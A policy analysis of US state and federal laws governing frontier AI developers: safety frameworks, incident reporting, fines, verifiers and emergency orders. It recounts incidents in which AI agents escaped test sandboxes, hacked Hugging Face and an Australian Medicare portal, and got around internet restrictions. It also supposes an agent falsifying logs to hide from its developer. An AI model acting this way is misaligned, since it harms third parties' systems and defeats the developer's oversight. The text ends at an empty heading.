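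A legal duty to report incidents would probably not have revealed the breach sooner, because such a duty usually starts when the developer learns of the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A duty to monitor tests while they are running would have had a better chance of exposing the attack in time.

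Any law would also have to cover models that a company has not released. The agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. A breakout from a test seems to fit that exception, but this reading could be disputed.

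Anthropic's incidents make a stronger case for mandatory monitoring and reporting. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models were involved and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. If it had detected and reported the earliest breach when it happened, OpenAI would have had more than two months' warning that such tests could affect real systems. A rule requiring Anthropic to monitor its tests and warn other developers might have produced that warning, but a rule requiring it only to report what it knew would not have helped if it had not yet noticed the breach.

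ixbt.com's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after that month's attack. The team had assessed the most severe risks from the company's strongest models. OpenAI divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams and kept the Preparedness Framework in place. This could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it also leaves no single group whose main job is to look for the worst cases. A company can make a change like this without changing its framework, so a law that covers only the published text would not address it.

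### Pauses that no law ordered

The best evidence that companies will hold themselves back also comes from the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes the Hugging Face attack and the early findings about Astra as two signs of growing risk. OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Business Today quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with the affected work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that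 took.

OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days later, on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the start of a limited release two days later.

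The framework worked much as OpenAI designed it to. The company saw a warning sign, stopped some work, strengthened its safeguards and restricted the release. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the model and the safeguards, and lifted the pause, all in under four weeks. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the safeguards were good enough or whether OpenAI would have waited six months if necessary.

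Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August. None of the promises to delay in its policy had clearly taken effect, so the company did more than it had committed to. People who think companies can be trusted without a law could fairly cite this. It also shows that a framework's text is a poor guide to what a company will do, because companies may do more or less than they promise.

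OpenAI had to stop again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, a broad category. So the August changes had not fully fixed the problem, but this time OpenAI itself caught the agent.

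The act of restraint that sacrificed the most may have been OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits. Self-protection explains this decision less well than it explains the pauses after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over test results it could have kept private. Still, the company was already under close scrutiny, and releasing a model that might attack someone would have been a commercial risk as well as a danger to the public.

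By November OpenAI had made some of these measures routine. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers, which partly meets the Future of Life Institute's request. It trains frontier models without live internet access and acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. Opponents of a law can point out that OpenAI announced stricter rules five weeks after the attack, far faster than most legislatures could have acted.

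Yet OpenAI described these rules in blog posts, while its latest published framework still dated from April 2025. A law that held OpenAI to its published framework could therefore have enforced the older rules and left the stricter ones optional. Such a law also would not have made much difference to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back anyway. A law that required someone outside the company to check the new test results before release could matter more when OpenAI decides that the model is ready.

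## State laws that require a company to publish and follow its framework

The smallest legal addition to company safety frameworks is a law that lets each company write its own framework but allows the state to punish the company for having no framework, misdescribing it or breaking it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law. The three laws share most of their wording, with a few main differences.

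### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

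The act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The ten subjects also include the company's review before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, and the risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons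 for the change within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, which can be part of the technical document that companies already publish with a model. A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the original for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

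SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but the act sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

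The act's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the company punishes an employee for reporting, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

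### What New York, Illinois and Connecticut did differently

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, but a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

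The main difference between New York's law and California's is the deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed to copy California, which gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. Legislators got her to accept 72 hours, counted from when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. This matters because a company can spend weeks confirming what happened.

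New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers will pay for it. The office can make rules, including ones that require companies to report or publish more. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to a licence.

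Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) stress in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent third-party audit. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have a framework and commission the audit. A developer that becomes large after that date has 90 days to arrange its first audit.

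The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The audit covers only compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

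California's whistleblower protection is arguably stronger than Illinois's, because SB 53 gives employees their own right to sue, while Illinois employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's protection as stronger, citing an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 has all three. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

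Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), requires much less of frontier developers. Its section on them protects whistleblowers but does not require a framework, a public report or notice of an incident. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes the act, which was enacted on 27 May 2026, as a broad law that also covers companion chatbots and the use of AI in employment.

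| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5 (frontier section) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 1 October 2026; internal channel by 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Developers above 10^26 operations doing business in the state |
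| What the company publishes | Framework; report with each new model | As California, but the framework must be detailed | As California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Nothing |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from finding that one occurred, or from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
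| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Nobody |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit | None |
| Whistleblower rights | Protection from retaliation, anonymous internal channel, right to sue | None in the act | Protection from retaliation, anonymous internal channel | Protection from retaliation, anonymous internal channel |
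| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In New York and Illinois, the agency that administers the law can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement.

### Would a company have had to report the Medicare breach?

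Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively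 minor".

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon.

SB 53 was the only one of the three reporting laws in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, so they can be tested together. The agent is assumed to have run on a model above the compute threshold.

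- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. The agent broke into somebody else's server, and OpenAI's weights were not involved.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A cyberattack without human supervision is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but a catastrophe also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
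- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. The breach hurt nobody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent got around the Australian government's controls, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI may have missed the breach for weeks simply because nobody was looking for it.

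None of the three laws would therefore have required OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. Connecticut's has no reporting duty at all.

Suppose the agent had also falsified its activity logs to hide the break-in from OpenAI, and this deception had demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had discovered this on 12 August, the deadline for reporting it would have been 27 August in California and 15 August in New York and Illinois. The deadline in New York and Illinois would have been earlier if OpenAI already had reason to believe that an incident had occurred. A report on 10 September would have been two weeks late in California and nearly four weeks late in the other two states.

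When a reporting deadline starts could matter as much as how long it is. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". In California, a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished that work. That defence would be weak in New York or Illinois if the early evidence already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told Australian legislators the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

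Even a prompt report would have gone to a US state government rather than to Australia. None of the laws requires a developer whose model breaks into a computer to tell the computer's owner. California's agency may pass a report to state bodies or the federal government, but the act does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australian ones, but it does not have to.

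SB 53 would also have done little to protect an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August, because it does not cover disclosures to a foreign government. It would have protected a report to California's attorney general only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI had violated the act. A minor breach that nobody had to report does not obviously give reasonable cause to believe either.

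The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is harder to classify. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a server and used it to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. They therefore got around OpenAI's own controls, which the Medicare agent apparently did not do. But it is debatable whether exploiting a flaw counts as deception, and whether a test of hacking ability was designed to provoke an escape. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called that a mistake.

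OpenAI proposed an amendment on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This describes the Medicare breach well. OpenAI had documented that breach at least ten days earlier but did not tell Australia for another 19 days. The proposal would close a gap in monitoring, but as quoted it would not require developers to tell the victim.

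Legislators had a reason to set a high threshold for reporting, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, so the current definition could exclude most of the evidence that developers are losing control of their models. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, regardless of deaths or damage, would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

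### What a fine costs the largest developers

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The table compares the maximum penalties in the state laws with two larger ones. The daily fine is from a federal bill, which *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes. The percentage fine is the maximum that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models with $40 billion in annual revenue.

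| Penalty | Amount | Share of $40 billion in revenue | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, one violation | $1,000 | 0.0000025% | Under a second |
| California, one violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| Federal bill, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.9% | 3.3 days |
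| EU, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

If this company skips a month of promised tests and the earlier release raises that month's revenue by 1%, it gains about $33 million. California would have to prove 34 violations to cancel that gain with maximum fines, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 12.

The size of a fine therefore depends largely on how a court counts violations. The acts set a maximum "per violation" but leave unclear whether a company that ignores one clause of its framework for 60 days has committed one violation or 60. A daily fine like the one in the federal bill removes that ambiguity and gives a company a reason to correct a breach quickly. In the invented case where the Medicare agent falsified its logs, a report 14 days late could cost at most $1 million under SB 53 if the court counted one violation, or $14 million at the daily rate.

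The state fines take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, 80 times the share for the $40 billion company. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would remove that difference.

Losing a case could cost a company more than the maximum fine. A finding that it broke its own safety promises could drive away business customers and make it harder to hire researchers, and either might cost far more than $1 million. So the laws may still have some effect on companies that depend heavily on their reputation for safety, though they will have the least effect on companies without one.

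Lawmakers can raise the chance of detecting a breach more easily than they can raise the fine. California doesn't require an audit, and its act gives the attorney general no new power to inspect a developer, so the state relies largely on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. In Illinois, an auditor will see a developer's internal records every year, which could make hiding a breach of its framework much riskier even though the maximum fine is the same.

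### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Enforcement has had little time to develop. As of December 2026, California is the only one of the three states whose requirement to publish and follow a framework is in force. Incident reports there are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first annual report, with anonymized, aggregated figures, is not due until 1 January 2027.

A dispute in February 2026 gave an early idea of how an enforcement case might go. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

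OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a High model that could also work on its own for long periods. Its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The Midas Project could not test this defence in court because only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California's act has no express bar, but it authorises private suits only by employees over retaliation.

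If the attorney general did sue, the case would depend on what OpenAI's own document required. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company can benefit from its own vague wording. The act does provide that courts should read it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might help the state, but that provision applies to the statute and not to a company's promises.

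OpenAI has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, so anyone making a similar complaint today might first have to establish which document the law makes binding.

### Can a company comply by promising little?

The main objection to these laws is that a company can satisfy them with an undemanding framework, and the texts largely support this objection. A developer has to describe its thresholds but may set them as high as it likes. It also has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the laws set no minimum level of access for them. No official has to approve the framework.

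The laws could encourage companies to promise less. Before 2026, a company got credit for making a strict, precise promise and risked only embarrassment for breaking it. Now it can be fined. A company could also put its ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and the promises it can most easily keep in the document the law requires.

So far the evidence for such a retreat is mixed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition and did not mention the risk of a fine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more risks than its older framework, but it also addresses the EU's code of practice, so the additions cannot all be attributed to SB 53.

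A company can also change its framework easily. It has 30 days to publish a material change, and the acts do not require it to publish the new version before relying on it. It might weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the weaker version a month later. The attorney general could respond that only the published framework counts, but none of the acts resolves this question. A rule that no change takes effect until the company has published it would remove the doubt and place almost no burden on an honest developer.

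The objection applies less to the rest of each law. A company with a weak framework still has to summarise its test results before each release, report incidents that meet the definition and, outside New York, not retaliate against whistleblowers. It also has to be truthful about risks and safeguards that its framework doesn't mention. If OpenAI abandoned the stricter measures it announced in its 2026 blog posts while still claiming to follow them, California could sue over the false statement.

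Publication also makes a weak framework easier to spot. The Future of Life Institute could notice the missing release procedure at xAI only because xAI had published a framework. SB 53 requires xAI to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, so omitting that description entirely might break the law. But xAI could comply by adding a sentence promising that executives will consider the results, without making any release less likely.

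New York is best equipped to deal with a one-line description. Its attorney general could argue that one line is not a detailed description, and its new office could make rules requiring companies to publish more. But the act gives the office no express power to set a danger threshold or to reject a safeguard as too weak.

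## Who decides whether a framework is good enough

Under the state laws, the developer decides how much testing is enough and what to do about the results. If its safety framework promises two weeks of tests, an auditor can confirm that it ran them without judging whether two weeks is long enough or whether the developer may release the model.

The result of a compliance audit can easily differ from a judgment of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's weak test safeguards would probably have passed such an audit just before the Hugging Face attack, while another developer could fail one for testing a harmless model late.

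### Why a public body might have the final say

A company that releases a frontier model exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Engineers can estimate how likely a disaster is, but that estimate alone can't determine how much risk the public should bear. Many supporters of a law conclude that officials who answer to voters should decide. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants binding rules that apply during a model's development, before its release and after people are using it. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the group's call for "real rules, not voluntary guardrails".

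This argument applies even to a very careful lab, which would still be deciding how much danger other people should face. But it doesn't show that officials would choose more safely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, and an official who agreed with him might accept more risk than some of the labs would. So a person could favor a public decision on principle while expecting it to be worse than a lab's.

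Firms often impose risks on strangers without asking permission, as carmakers do on pedestrians. But carmakers have to meet safety standards set by public bodies, so the comparison mostly favours a law. A better argument for leaving the decision to companies is that Congress has had years to act and has left the matter to them, which is also a decision by elected officials. How much that counts depends on whether Congress chose to leave it alone or simply could not agree.

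Polls are good evidence that most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but they can't show whether those people are right, or whether legislators should prefer an audit or a licence. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In an exit poll after November's midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But that question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on safety frameworks. Similarly, someone who wants more regulation of AI may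 be thinking of jobs or faked videos.

### How the FRONTIER Act divides the decision

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules and license outside verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It developed from part of a 269-page discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier. The bill would sort developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers would also have the duties of the tiers below.

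| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a framework; commission a yearly compliance audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
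| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A lab that had spent $20 billion on its models but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework, even if it used a powerful model heavily in-house. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the office could not extend the law to cover it.

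The bill goes beyond the state laws by letting an official set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue them and would review them every year. They would have to address each subject a framework covers, including danger thresholds, so a company might no longer be able to set a threshold as high as it liked. But the July text may not make these requirements binding. The clause requiring companies to have a framework lists what it must contain without mentioning them, and the fines are for violating that section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as having to conform to the minimum requirements, so the sponsors presumably meant them to be binding, and one added phrase would make that clear.

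The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. It counts any loss of control, not only one that causes death or injury, but it does not define "loss of control". An agent that breaks into a stranger's server would arguably qualify, so OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI's safeguards.

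Critics have questioned who would hold these powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. That weakens the claim that the decision would rest with someone who answers to the public. The earlier draft gave much of the work to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI.

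On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would let more protective state laws survive, and that she had not released the full text ten days later. The July version was therefore still the only complete statement of the federal powers at the end of November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

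### What happens when a verifier finds a problem

The bill calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing and judging safeguards. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. A licensed organization would then have access to a developer's records, staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company, and would report at least every six months.

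Suppose a verifier finds that a company's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. The verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

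The company faces fines if it fails to hire a verifier, refuses access, misses a deadline or misrepresents the facts in its response to the Under Secretary. But the section on verification doesn't expressly require it to carry out the recommendations, so it might comply by replying on time that it disagrees. The verifier must refer the case for a possible emergency order only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. So an outsider judges whether the safeguards are adequate, but the developer still decides what to do about most failures.

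Publicity might be enough for some companies, because a customer or insurer could act on a verifier's finding that a model was unsafe, and a later lawsuit could cite it. But a company could redact the details that would help outsiders understand the problem, though the Under Secretary would review the redactions if an official complained.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants to close this gap. It asks Congress for tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). Congress could, for instance, fine a developer for each day it leaves a serious deficiency open, or stop it from offering the model to new customers until the deficiency is fixed. But a private verifier's opinion would then carry the force of law. Having the Under Secretary confirm the finding first would keep that power with the government,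 though it would add some delay.

California legislators have proposed other ways of using private checkers. SB 813, introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In early versions, developers who chose to have a model certified gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The FRONTIER Act instead makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives legal protection to the verifier. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct. The state would then know who the auditors are, but enrolment is a much weaker check than a licence that depends on their methods.

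### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would judge whether safeguards are good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the harms. This test is the closest thing in the bill to a limit on acceptable risk, and it could permit a great deal of risk.

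A model might, for example, bring $100 billion in benefits but carry a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is 5% of that, or $50 billion. The benefits are twice as large, so the model passes.

Now suppose that another $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of disaster to 1%. That would reduce expected losses by $40 billion, but the bill's test, read literally, would not require the work because the model already passes. A test that weighed the cost of each further safeguard against its benefit would require it. The bill's test also allows more danger as a model becomes more valuable, even though most of the benefits may go to the company and its customers while most of the victims are outsiders.

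Still, someone has to weigh risks against benefits, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would ban every frontier model, including one that might help cure a common disease. Writing the comparison into law at least requires someone to make it openly. Because the estimates are so uncertain, the verifier could also require benefits to exceed risks by a wide margin, and the Under Secretary could make that a minimum requirement for assessments.

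But the test is an awkward one for a technical organisation to apply. An expert in computer security may be well qualified to judge a safeguard against hacking, but has no special knowledge of how much a model will add to the economy or how to weigh that against lost lives. The verifier would probably have to rely on the developer's own forecast of the benefits. If the case for a law is that elected officials should decide how much risk the public bears, it would be better for Congress or the Under Secretary to set a limit on that risk and leave verifiers to check whether it is met.

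### Who has to act before a model is stopped

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to be "present or impending", and the harm would have to be as large as a catastrophe under the state laws. This power would cover developers in all three tiers.

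The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have ten days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding and last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

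A company could ask a federal court in Washington to overturn a final order, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order might therefore keep a model switched off for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, that would mean about $1.2 billion in lost revenue, which is more than the $1 billion in damage at which the bill starts to count a harm as a catastrophe.

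Anthropic's draft bill would protect developers from that kind of mistake. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, meet the same thresholds of deaths and damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft also requires safety tests, published plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the department. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

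One concern is that a company wrote the conditions for stopping its own products. But requiring a court order might prevent a president from using an emergency power to punish a company he disliked, because a judge would see the evidence first. Judges can also act within days when a danger is urgent. However, they know little about frontier models, and the government would have to prove its case while the model remained in use.

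Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to satisfy the government and obtain a licence before releasing a model. According to CSIS, OpenAI itself once openly advocated licences for powerful models.

These differences matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers find that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, but they need two months to be sure. Under a licensing law, the model's release would be delayed by two months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement, but would then need a firm enough finding to keep it stopped. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably stay in use unless the judge found the early evidence convincing. Since experts will often disagree about a new model, who must prove what could affect more decisions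 than the exact definition of a catastrophe.

Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an unreleased model. Emergency orders would cover such a model, but the government would first have to know of the danger, and OpenAI itself learned of its agents' role too late to prevent the attack. An order could still have stopped further tests. OpenAI paused some of its work voluntarily, so the power would have been more useful against a company that refused to pause.

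The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might then have to justify a measure like June's export-control directive against Anthropic's models on other grounds. A company that fears arbitrary intervention could therefore prefer this bill to no law.

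### Whether verifiers can do the job

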